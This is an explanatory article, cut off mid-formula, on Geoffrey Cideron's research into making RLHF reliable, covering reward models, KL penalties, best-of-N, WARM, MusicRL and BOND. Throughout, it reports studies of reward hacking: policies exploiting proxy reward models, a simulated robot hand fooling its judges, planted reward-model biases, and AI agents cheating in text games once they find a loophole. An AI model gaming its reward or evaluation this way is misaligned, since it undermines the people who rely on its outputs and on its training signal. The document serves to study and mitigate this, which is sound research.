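# Geoffrey Cideron's work on making RLHF more reliable at Google DeepMind

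## How RLHF works and fails, and Cideron's work before 2024

Geoffrey Cideron is a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind who uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune generative models of text and music. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce those that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second network that has learned to predict which of two outputs people prefer. That score only approximates what people want, and much of Cideron's work deals with the problems that arise when a model is trained heavily to maximize it.

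Five of Cideron's papers from 2024 matter most here. According to *Geoffrey Cideron*, his page in the computer science bibliography dblp, he is first author of MusicRL, which trains a music generator on human preferences, and of Diversity-Rewarded CFG Distillation, which tries to keep a generator's output varied. He is fifth of seven authors on WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, tenth of twenty on BOND, which trains a model to imitate the best of many samples, and thirteenth of twenty on Conditional Language Policy, which trains one model to serve several objectives. In 2025 he appears in the long author lists of the reports on Gemma 3, a family of Google models, and the related medical models, MedGemma. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists him as a contributor, below the technical leads and core contributors. The dblp record runs to September 2025.

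Cideron does not appear to have published an essay or given an interview on alignment, so readers have to infer his views from papers he co-wrote.

### From human comparisons to a trained model

RLHF usually starts with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers first fine-tune it on example answers that people wrote. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it produces the SFT model. After this stage, RL researchers call the model in training a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, given the text so far.

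Next comes the reward model. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a network learns to give every answer a single number, r, that accounts for their choices. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. If A leads by 1, the formula gives it a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which is −log P of the choice the person made. If A leads by 1 and the person picks A, the loss is 0.31. If they pick the other answer, the loss is 1.31, and the update raises that answer's score relative to A's. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling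 laws for reward optimization*, describe this as the standard model of preferences in RLHF and add a parameter for how noisily people choose.

The last stage is RL against the reward model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write the objective that RLHF shares with several related methods as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

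Here x is a prompt, y is an answer from the policy π, and π_ref is a reference model, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the trained policy's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically. If every answer the policy gives is ten times as likely as under π_ref, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 (all logarithms here are natural). The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes the divergence.

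The policy that maximizes this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). This shifts probability from low-scoring answers to high-scoring ones, but an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its score. Keeping the divergence small therefore protects abilities that the reference model already has.

### Best-of-N and its cost in KL

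Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy at all. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence from the reference model is approximately

KL ≈ log N − (N − 1)/N

This follows from describing each answer by u, the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, it has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/N.

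The formula gives a divergence of about 1.2 for N = 8 (2.08 − 0.88) and about 5.9 for N = 1000 (6.91 − 1.00). Taking 125 times as many samples therefore increases the divergence about fivefold.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound and can be a loose one. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice among the N draws, as one would expect for long texts. They also showed that the best of N beats a single draw, as scored by the reward model, at most N/(N+1) of the time, which is 89% at N = 8.

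### Why quality rises and then falls

Reward hacking, or reward over-optimisation, means raising the reward model's score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of it in language models. Human labels cost too much for an experiment this large, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies, by RL or by best-of-N, and scored the results with the gold model.

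The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)
- RL: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a determines the early gain and b the later loss. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for RL. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so a policy could move further before quality declined. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, a divergence of about 10.

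Two mechanisms explain the shape of the curves. In the first, the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Choosing the highest-scoring answers then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances, so quality improves less than the proxy score indicates but never falls. Quality can fall only through the second mechanism, in which the policy produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues expected the second mechanism to cause most of the decline, but they based this on their interpretation of the curves and did not isolate the effect.

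They found that adding the KL penalty, a standard part of RLHF, worked like ending the run early. The policy stopped sooner along the same curve of gold score against divergence, and the curve did not rise. They warned that this could depend heavily on training settings. RL also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so KL is a poor measure for comparing different methods. The experiment leaves out another source of error, the gap between the labels people give and what they actually want.

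*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curves to methods that skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. It found over-optimisation there too, and the RL formula above fitted the GPT-4-judged win rates well. Aouad and colleagues added the amount of preference data to the analysis. In their model, the achievable gain grows as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the permitted divergence and M is the number of comparisons. The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their upper bound implies that going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by about a fifth, if every comparison is relevant to every prompt. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the law explained 97% to 99% of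 the variance.

### Three groups of problems

Over-optimisation is one of many problems with RLHF. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) group these problems by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. They also separate tractable problems, which better practice within RLHF could address, from fundamental ones, which require methods other than RLHF.

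The people who give feedback make mistakes, miss things and can be fooled. In one experiment, human judges watched flat images of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the judges' viewpoint and the object, which looked to them like reaching for it. Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose an evaluator always rates answer A at its true worth of 1. Answer B is worth 10, but the evaluator notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise rates it 0. A wins 60% of the comparisons, although its average rating is 1 and B's is 4.

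Evaluators in three well-known projects agreed with each other or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time, and a reward model that gives each response a single score treats this disagreement as noise. A reward model can also generalize wrongly from correct labels. Casper and colleagues class reward hacking as a fundamental problem, and note that without a KL penalty, language models trained with RL often learn to produce nonsense that scores well.

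The policy can fail even when the reward is perfect. It may learn a goal that matched the intended one only during training, or users may deliberately make it misbehave. RL also narrows the range of outputs, a problem called mode collapse, which Casper and colleagues consider tractable. Evidence for this narrowing has grown since their paper. *EliteReplay* (2026) cites studies reporting that RL lowers diversity compared with supervised fine-tuning, and that a base model often solves more problems than its RL-trained version when both get many attempts.

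WARM addresses the reward model, while BOND and Diversity-Rewarded CFG Distillation address the policy.

### QD-RL: training for quality and diversity

Cideron had worked on diversity before he turned to language models. His first papers, in 2019 and 2020, were about training agents to follow written instructions. Then, at the AI company InstaDeep, he was first author of *QD-RL* (Cideron, Pierrot and colleagues, 2020), which presents a method for training a population of agents to be both good and different from one another. "QD" stands for quality-diversity, a family of search methods that collect many solutions that are each good in their own way. Those methods had mostly relied on evolution (random variation and selection), which needs an enormous number of trials. The QD-RL method replaces the random variation with RL.

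The algorithm keeps an archive of past agents and repeats a cycle:

1. It selects agents from the archive's Pareto front, the set of agents that no other agent beats on both reward and novelty.
2. It trains half of them to earn more reward and the other half to be more novel. Novelty is the average squared distance between an agent's outcome (where it ends up in a maze, for example) and the nearest outcomes in the archive.
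3. It tests the updated agents and adds them to the archive.

The test was a maze in which the reward increases as the agent's straight-line distance to the exit decreases. An agent that only follows this reward walks into a dead end. This differs from reward hacking because the exit does have the highest reward, but the agent cannot reach it by small improvements.

In a simple version with a moving point, four agents trained only for reward got stuck and scored −128. Agents trained only for novelty averaged −111, with wide variation between runs. Adding Pareto selection to novelty training brought the score to −35, and the full method reached −29. So nearly all of the improvement came from novelty and selection, and training for reward added little.

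In a harder maze, with a simulated four-legged robot, QD-RL needed about 500 million steps to come within an average distance of 10 from the goal, while competing evolutionary methods needed 8 to 9 billion. The figures for those methods came from an earlier paper, and QD-RL's results varied widely across its five runs. QD-RL also requires someone to decide beforehand which outcomes count as different. Final position is an obvious measure in a maze, but there is no obvious one for prose or music.

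A later version appeared in 2022, with Cideron as fifth of nine authors. The survey *Combining Evolution and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Policy Search* (2022) distinguishes the Pareto-front algorithm from its successor, which uses MAP-Elites, a method that divides the possible outcomes into cells and keeps the best agent in each. *EliteReplay* has since applied the general idea to language models by building an archive of varied solutions from a base model and replaying them during RL.

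### Rewarding summaries that stick to the source

By 2023 Cideron was at Google Research and working on text. He was fifth of nineteen authors on *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret et al., 2023), which tried to stop summarisation models from inventing facts. The method is closely related to RLHF, but its reward comes from an existing textual entailment classifier, which predicts whether one text supports another, rather than from human comparisons of summaries.

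The classifier reads the article and the finished summary, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "the article supports this summary". The policy receives that reward only at the last token. At every token it also receives a KL term, log(π_SL / π_RL), which compares the probability that the original supervised model gave the token with the probability that the RL policy gives it. The total is

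(1 − α) · entailment reward + α · KL term

Training on the entailment reward alone encourages reward hacking, since a very short or vague summary rarely contradicts anything. The KL term keeps the policy close to a model that can already summarise. Roit and colleagues trained one version with a weak penalty (α = 0.1) and one with a stronger penalty (α = 0.2).

They tested both on XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary. For 100 test articles, three raters answered yes-or-no questions about each summary. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers for the models with 11 billion parameters. The margins of error are about five points in every column except the first.

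| Summaries from | Comprehensible | Supported by article | Covers the main point | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 99.0 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 |
| Supervised model, training data filtered by the classifier | 96.3 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 |
| RL, weak KL penalty | 98.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 |
| RL, stronger KL penalty | 98.0 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 |
| XSum's own reference summaries | 99.3 | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 |

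RL with the weak penalty roughly doubled the share of supported summaries, and raters also found them more relevant and more concise. Filtering the training data with the same classifier barely helped, so the gain came from using the classifier as a reward. The version with the weaker penalty did better than the one with the stronger penalty on every question. This policy had probably not yet reached the point on Gao and colleagues' curves where quality falls. But the two versions also used different sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference between them.

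The classifier accepted a much larger share of summaries than the human raters did. On the full test set, it accepted 64% of the supervised model's summaries and 95% of those from RL with the weak penalty. This rise of 31 points is close to the 29-point rise among the raters, so most of the improvement seems to have been real. Some of it came from leaving out details. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict changed during training with the stronger penalty, and in 27 the policy had dropped a detail such as a time, a place or a cause.

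Outright reward hacking appeared in the smallest model, which had 220 million parameters. Trained with the same settings as the larger models, it learned to write summaries about half as long as the references. Summaries from the models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters barely changed in length. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger supervised model is a better anchor because it gives low probability to summaries that leave too much out.

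The KL penalty could not prevent errors that the classifier missed. Raters rejected 39 of the best policy's 100 summaries by majority vote, and 28 of those contained a small invention, such as a name, number or job title absent from the article. The classifier had accepted most of them, so training did not discourage these inventions.

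## Averaging reward models: the WARM paper of January 2024

A KL penalty limits how far a policy can exploit a faulty reward model, but it doesn't fix the faults. In *WARM* (Weight Averaged Reward Models), Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the reward model itself. A developer trains several reward models from the same starting network and averages their parameters into a single network that scores the policy's answers.

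### Two causes of reward hacking

Ramé and colleagues trace reward hacking to two weaknesses. One is distribution shift, which Gao and colleagues had also suspected of causing most of the decline in quality. RL moves the policy's answers away from the reward model's training data, and the reward model can give these unfamiliar answers more extreme scores. An undeserved high score then pulls the policy towards similar answers, where the scores are even less reliable.

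The other weakness is inconsistent labels. Labellers make mistakes, and they often judge by simple signs such as length, bullet points and politeness. A reward model can memorise mistaken labels, which makes its scores less stable.

Prediction ensembling, which runs several reward models and averages their scores, was already a partial remedy. But it uses memory and compute in proportion to the number of models, and RL requires a score for every answer the policy produces.

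### The procedure

WARM works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers, saving checkpoints along the way.
2. Add a final layer that outputs a single score, and train that layer alone while the rest of the network stays fixed. Every reward model starts with this same layer.
3. Fine-tune M copies on the same preference data with the Bradley-Terry loss. Each run sees the comparisons in a different order and uses slightly different settings. Runs can also start from different SFT checkpoints.
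4. Average the M sets of parameters: φ_WARM = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M.

The main experiments used ten reward models, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0001 and SFT checkpoints from steps 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000. Ramé and colleagues ranked the ten by accuracy on a test set of unfamiliar summaries and averaged the best M.

Scoring an answer with WARM takes as much compute as with one reward model, but training takes M times as much. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) left WARM out of its comparison for this reason.

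### Why averaged networks still work

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually produces a network that doesn't work, because two networks can do the same computation with their internal units in a different order. If one network stores feature a in its first unit and feature b in its second, and the other does the reverse, both units of the averaged network hold the same blend of a and b.

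Shared pretraining avoids this. Networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model stay close enough together that a mixture of them still works, a property called linear mode connectivity. For two reward models φ₁ and φ₂, and any λ between 0 and 1, it means that

Acc((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) ≥ (1 − λ)·Acc(φ₁) + λ·Acc(φ₂)

where Acc is the share of comparisons that a model ranks correctly. If both models score 76%, every mixture of the two must score at least 76%. The property fails for networks trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random parameters. Training the final layer first also helps, because it stops fine-tuning from distorting the pretrained features.

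The idea of averaging weights came from work on image classifiers. Model soups, which Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, average the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one pretrained network. Ramé's DiWA, from the same year, averages the weights from deliberately varied training runs to improve accuracy on unfamiliar data. WARM was the first method to average the weights of reward models.

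Ramé and colleagues confirmed that the property held for pairs of reward models. The averaged models were slightly more accurate than the individual ones on unfamiliar summaries, with all accuracies between roughly 75.8% and 76.5%. Averaging two checkpoints from a single run helped less than averaging models from separate runs, because the checkpoints were too similar.

Linear mode connectivity can also fail after shared pretraining. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports mixing the weights of a fine-tuned image reward model with those of the pretrained model it came from. No mixture predicted preferences better than the fine-tuned model, and accuracy on visual understanding was lower than a linear interpolation between the two models' accuracies. WARM instead averages several fine-tuned models, but developers who use it should still test for linear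 mode connectivity.

### How weight averaging differs from ensembling

When the M reward models are close together, weight averaging and ensembling give nearly the same scores. Near the average φ̄, the score of each model is approximately

r(φᵢ) ≈ r(φ̄) + g · (φᵢ − φ̄)

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the parameters. The deviations φᵢ − φ̄ add up to zero, so the average of the M scores is approximately r(φ̄), the score of the averaged network.

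Weight averaging and ensembling give different results when some training labels are wrong. Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels, trained pairs of reward models and combined each pair both ways. The weight-averaged models reproduced fewer of the flipped labels than the ensembles did, by up to about six percentage points. They were slightly less accurate on the correct training labels but more accurate on unfamiliar summaries, by at most about two points.

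A toy model offers an explanation. Suppose the correct label y is +1 or −1, and each input contains several independent features that point to it. A training run either learns feature j (fⱼ = 1), with probability pⱼ, or misses it (fⱼ = 0). The network has two layers. The first passes on the features that the run has learned, and the second gives weight to those same features. One run's score is therefore

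r = y · Σ fⱼ · fⱼ · |zⱼ|²

with one fⱼ from each layer, where |zⱼ|² is the strength of the feature. Since fⱼ is 0 or 1, fⱼ · fⱼ equals fⱼ, which averages to pⱼ over many runs. An ensemble therefore gives

r = y · Σ pⱼ · |zⱼ|²

Weight averaging takes the average of each layer before multiplying them. Each layer contributes a factor of pⱼ, so the result is

r = y · Σ pⱼ² · |zⱼ|²

If 90% of runs learn one feature and 20% learn another that is equally strong, an ensemble gives the common feature 4.5 times the weight of the rare one (0.9 / 0.2), while weight averaging gives it about 20 times the weight (0.81 / 0.04). The rare feature might be a quirk that helps a run memorise wrong labels.

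Those figures assume a very large number of runs. With M runs, the expected weight under weight averaging is p² + p(1 − p)/M, so the advantage builds up gradually:

| Method | Weight at p = 0.9 | Weight at p = 0.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, any M | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| Weight average, M = 2 | 0.855 | 0.12 | 7.1 |
| Weight average, M = 6 | 0.825 | 0.067 | 12.4 |
| Weight average, very large M | 0.81 | 0.04 | 20.3 |

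In a network with L layers, the exponent becomes L, which would increase the contrast. Real networks learn features to varying degrees and in combination, so the model explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

By the same formula, weight averaging does not weaken a feature that every run learns, because p and p² are both 1. Ramé and colleagues concede that if each reward model relies mainly on the length of a summary, for example, WARM will probably do so too. The formula also suggests that a shared shortcut could gain influence relative to other features. Compared with a subtle sign of quality that half the runs learn, the shortcut has twice the weight in an ensemble and four times the weight after weight averaging.

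This matters for the second cause of reward hacking. Random labelling mistakes differ from one example to the next, and each run memorises them differently. But a habit such as preferring longer answers shifts labels in a consistent direction, so every run can learn it. The test with flipped labels, presumably chosen at random, reproduces only the random mistakes.

### The summarisation experiments

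Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries, using models from Google's PaLM family. A large PaLM model compared pairs of summaries and supplied the preference labels in place of people. The reward models were much smaller, and the policy was slightly larger than the reward models.

Two measures tracked quality. A "control" reward model, larger than the ones under test, scored each summary. It agreed with the AI labeller on 80.1% of unfamiliar comparisons. The AI labeller also compared summaries from different policies directly, which gave win rates.

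In best-of-N sampling, with N as high as 1,000, summaries chosen by WARM beat randomly chosen ones up to 92.5% of the time. No other selection method reached a 50% win rate against WARM with six models.

With unflipped labels, the policy trained with M = 6 for 3,500 steps beat the SFT model in 99.8% of comparisons and beat a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model in 79.4%. The second figure is more informative because every RL policy beat the SFT model. With a quarter of the labels flipped, WARM still reached higher control scores than single reward models or the ensemble.

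WARM delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. The control score rose and then collapsed in every case, though the collapse came later when more models were averaged. Going from six models to ten delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect this was because the last four models were the least accurate. They also found that the best KL penalty was weaker with WARM than with a single reward model, since the policy could move further from its starting point before quality fell.

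The main weakness of this evidence is that the same AI labeller produced the training labels and decided the win rates. The experiments therefore measure how well a policy satisfies that labeller. If the labeller favours long summaries, a policy that learns to write them will win comparisons even if its summaries are no better for readers. No human raters checked the results, and the paper does not report how long the policies' summaries were.

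The reward models were also selected using data that developers may lack. The test set for ranking them held 92,000 labelled comparisons, and some of the summaries came from models already trained with RLHF. A developer with that many labels on newer outputs could train on them instead.

### How strong was the comparison with ensembles?

Ramé and colleagues tested ensembles of only two reward models, citing the amount of computation required. WARM with two models beat the two-model ensemble in both best-of-N and RL. The experiments don't show how WARM with six models compares with an ensemble of six.

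The WARM paper also tested only the simplest kind of ensemble, which averages its members' scores. Thomas Coste and colleagues had studied more cautious rules in 2023. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) describes one rule that uses the lowest score any member gives and another that adjusts the average for uncertainty. An answer that fools one reward model then gains little if another rejects it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites experiments in which cautious rules greatly reduced over-optimisation, particularly with noisy labels. WARM's advantage over a plain average under label noise may therefore not hold against these rules. Weight averaging cannot use them because it produces a single model, which gives only one score per answer.

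Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, also writing in 2023, were less optimistic about ensembles. They found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the members often shared the same errors, according to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025). They also found, as Ramé and colleagues note, that simple averaging often did about as well as the more complex rules. WARM is also vulnerable to shared errors, perhaps more so than ensembles, because weight averaging requires reward models with the same architecture and pretraining, while an ensemble can combine models that differ in both. However, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* warns that even different models can make the same errors once a policy optimises against them.

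### An outside test

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared WARM with other defences on a general chatbot task. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge the answers. DeepSeek-V3 is newer than the training data and could not have supplied the labels, so the test avoids the main weakness of the original experiments.

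The table shows results after one pass through the training data. The win rate is against the SFT model and corrects for length. MT-Bench is a separate test of conversation.

| Method | Win rate | Length relative to SFT | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50.0% | 1.0 | 4.56 |
| PPO, single reward model | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.93 |
| PPO with ODIN | 0.0% | 4.1 | 1.36 |
| PPO with WARM | 60.7% | 1.2 | 4.73 |
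| PPO with Minmax | 67.0% | 1.3 | 4.88 |
| PPO with PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 | 5.06 |

WARM prevented a near-total collapse, and its answers were only about a fifth longer than the SFT model's. ODIN, which separates length from quality inside the reward model, produced the longest answers of the group. The size of WARM's lead over plain PPO depends partly on the timing of the comparison, since the plain policy had been better earlier in training. A stronger KL penalty also improved plain PPO.

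Two methods did better than WARM with less compute, since each needs only one reward model. Minmax rescales the reward using the lowest and highest values seen so far. PAR, which Fu and colleagues proposed, replaces the reward r with 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))), where r_ref is the score of a reference answer. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the new answer beats the reference. It cannot exceed 1, so raising an already high score adds almost nothing to the reward. Developers could also combine PAR with WARM.

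### Correcting for drift directly

WARM makes a reward model less erratic on unfamiliar answers, but the training data still come from older policies. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that ensembles and WARM therefore do not address distribution shift directly. Their method pauses RL at intervals to retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, without new labels, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is more likely to produce.

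On TL;DR, this raised a one-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model. Much of the gain may have come from another change, measuring the KL penalty from the most recent policy instead of the SFT model. In a breakdown with one run per variant, plain PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with the new KL reference 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. Ackermann and colleagues did not test WARM, but suggest their method could work alongside such improvements to the reward model.

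### Biases that every reward model shares

In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee give a clear example of a shared bias. They trained a language model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", its better answers tended to mention "AI" and its worse answers did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred answer mentioned "AI" in 41% of the resulting pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. Human judges showed a similar pattern.

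When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79% of the time, but the reward model gave the higher score to the one with it in 77% of such pairs. RL then raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19% to nearly 100%. The same approach amplified more harmful biases under best-of-N, including sexism and the promotion of particular brands.

Hahm and colleagues tried several defences, including WARM, and none solved the problem without making the answers worse. The toy model predicts this, because every reward model learns from the same data and can pick up the same link between the keyword and quality. Hahm and colleagues built that link into the policy on purpose, so their experiment shows that the failure is possible but not how often it happens by accident.

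Reward models from different developers also make serious errors. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open models on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the reward. The models' averages for scoring the good answer higher ranged from 68% to 84% of pairs. On an attack called "hedge stripping", one model did so only 21% of the time and another 40%, both worse than guessing. Larger models were not reliably better.

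A developer could use WARM for random errors and add a separate correction for a known bias such as length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show a risk in this approach in *Reward Bias Substitution*. When they added a length penalty to the reward while training a three-billion-parameter model, its answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The reward model apparently gave higher scores to confident answers as well as long ones, so training increased the policy's confidence once longer answers no longer raised the reward.

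Tests on a fixed set of answers cannot reveal the new bias, since it appears only after a policy has trained against the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough evidence that it had removed a bias without creating another problem. They recommend training or selecting answers against the corrected reward and then measuring several traits at once, such as length, confidence and flattery.

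### Hacking without a reward model

WARM averages the weights of reward models, so it can help only when the reward comes from a learned model. AI agents often get their reward from a fixed rule instead, such as whether a program passes its tests or a player wins a game. WARM can't stop an agent from exploiting a loophole in such a rule, because there are no reward-model weights to average.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) studied this behaviour in text-based games. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each completed 20 runs, keeping a memory of earlier games. They often needed several games to discover a way to cheat, but once a model had cheated, it almost always did so again. Two other models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, did not cheat in this test.

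## Raising reward while staying close to the starting model, 2024 to 2025

WARM changes the reward model. Cideron's next two papers, MusicRL and BOND, are mainly about raising the policy's reward without letting the policy drift too far from its starting model.

### MusicRL: RLHF for a music generator

In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) applied RLHF to MusicLM, a Google model that generates music from a text description. MusicLM works much like a language model, predicting sound as a sequence of tokens, one at a time. Some tokens encode the long-term structure of the piece, and others encode the detail of the sound. The researchers used RL to train the stage that predicts the structure and the coarse detail, and a separate model then filled in the fine detail.

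The policy trained on three rewards:

- Text adherence: an existing model called MuLan measures how closely a clip matches its prompt, on a scale from −1 to 1.
- Audio quality: a network predicts the rating from 1 to 5 that people would give the sound. It learned from clips that three raters each had scored, with instructions to judge only the acoustic quality.
- User preferences: Google put MusicLM online, where each prompt produced two 20-second clips and users could award a trophy to the one they preferred. They received no instructions about what to judge. Cideron and colleagues kept only the cases in which the user had listened to both clips, which left 300,000 comparisons for training and testing a Bradley-Terry reward model.

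As in the earlier summarisation work, the objective combines reward with a KL penalty, here measured from the original MusicLM. The RL algorithm is a version of REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods for training a policy. A second network predicts the policy's reward, and when a clip receives more than predicted, the update makes its tokens more likely.

### What the preference model learned

The preference model picked the user's favourite in only 60% of the 15,000 comparisons held out for testing. Members of the research team also agreed with the users 60% of the time, on 156 comparisons. Agreement on summaries in a well-known OpenAI dataset was 73% to 77%.

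A reward model that predicts people's choices with 60% accuracy can still be useful. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if one clip's true score is 0.4 higher than the other's, people choose it only 60% of the time, so even a perfect model would predict only 60% of their choices. Training on 285,000 comparisons can average out much of this randomness. But accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the wrong predictions are due to randomness in people's choices rather than error in the model.

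Cideron and colleagues also tried to find out what shaped users' preferences. Removing the prompt from the preference model's input barely changed its accuracy. Users chose the clip with the higher text-adherence score 51.6% of the time and the clip with the higher audio-quality score 53.3% of the time. When the preference model was given only three to five seconds of each clip, its accuracy fell to 56%, which suggests that users cared about how the music developed. However, both clips came from the same prompt and the same generator, so they may often have matched the prompt about equally well, which would make text adherence look less important than it is.

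The next table shows how training on each reward changed the two automatic scores.

| Reward used in training | Audio quality (1 to 5) | Text adherence (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (MusicLM) | 3.5 | 0.58 |
| Text adherence | 4.1 | 0.71 |
| Audio quality | 4.6 | 0.61 |
| Both automatic rewards | 4.4 | 0.71 |
| User preferences | 4.0 | 0.55 |

Text adherence fell slightly under training on user preferences, as one would expect from a reward model that makes little use of the prompt.

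### Human ratings and over-optimisation

Human raters with more than six years' experience of listening to varied musical styles compared clips for 101 prompts, with three raters per pair. Excluding ties, the model trained on both automatic rewards beat MusicLM in 83% of comparisons, and the model trained on user preferences beat it in 74%. A third model, trained first on the automatic rewards and then on user preferences, beat MusicLM 87% of the time, the automatic-reward model 66% and the user-preference model 62%.

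Over-optimisation appeared in two ways. After about 10,000 steps of training on audio quality alone, the music's scores from the preference model began to fall. When training on user preferences went on too long, text adherence fell sharply. In both cases, the evidence is that one learned score fell while another rose. The researchers had no equivalent of the "gold" reward model that Gao and colleagues used, and the raters heard only checkpoints that the researchers had picked by looking at the scores and listening.

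Cideron and colleagues hypothesise that training in sequence beat training on all three rewards at once because the rewards optimise at different speeds. The policy began to over-optimise the user-preference reward in fewer than 2,000 steps, while the automatic rewards took around 10,000 steps to optimise. A joint run would therefore have to stop too early for the automatic rewards or too late for user preferences. Training in sequence may also have done better because the second stage measured the KL penalty from the first stage's model, which let the policy move further from MusicLM.

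Users supplied the preferences by choosing whichever clip they liked, while a separate group of raters judged the results with instructions to consider text adherence, audio quality and overall appeal. Two of those criteria match the automatic rewards, so the evaluation may have favoured the model trained on them. Cideron and colleagues acknowledge the difference between the two groups and suggest measuring improvement with users directly. The users had also compared clips from a different version of MusicLM, so there was some distribution shift for the preference model from the start.

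Herremans and Roy (2025), in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*, describe MusicRL as the first music generator fine-tuned on human feedback at scale. They note that its preference data remain private, which makes the work hard to reproduce. Cideron used a MusicRL model as the starting point for Diversity-Rewarded CFG Distillation.

### BOND: training a policy to match best-of-N

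Best-of-N sampling achieves a high reward for its KL divergence, but it has to generate N answers for every one it returns. *BOND*, short for best-of-N distillation (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), trains a policy to produce the same kind of answer in a single attempt. Distillation means training a model to imitate the output of a process that uses more compute.

To do this, they first work out how likely best-of-N is to return a given answer y. As before, u is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than y. If the reference model rarely gives the same answer twice, then

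π_BoN(y) ≈ N · u^(N−1) · π_ref(y)

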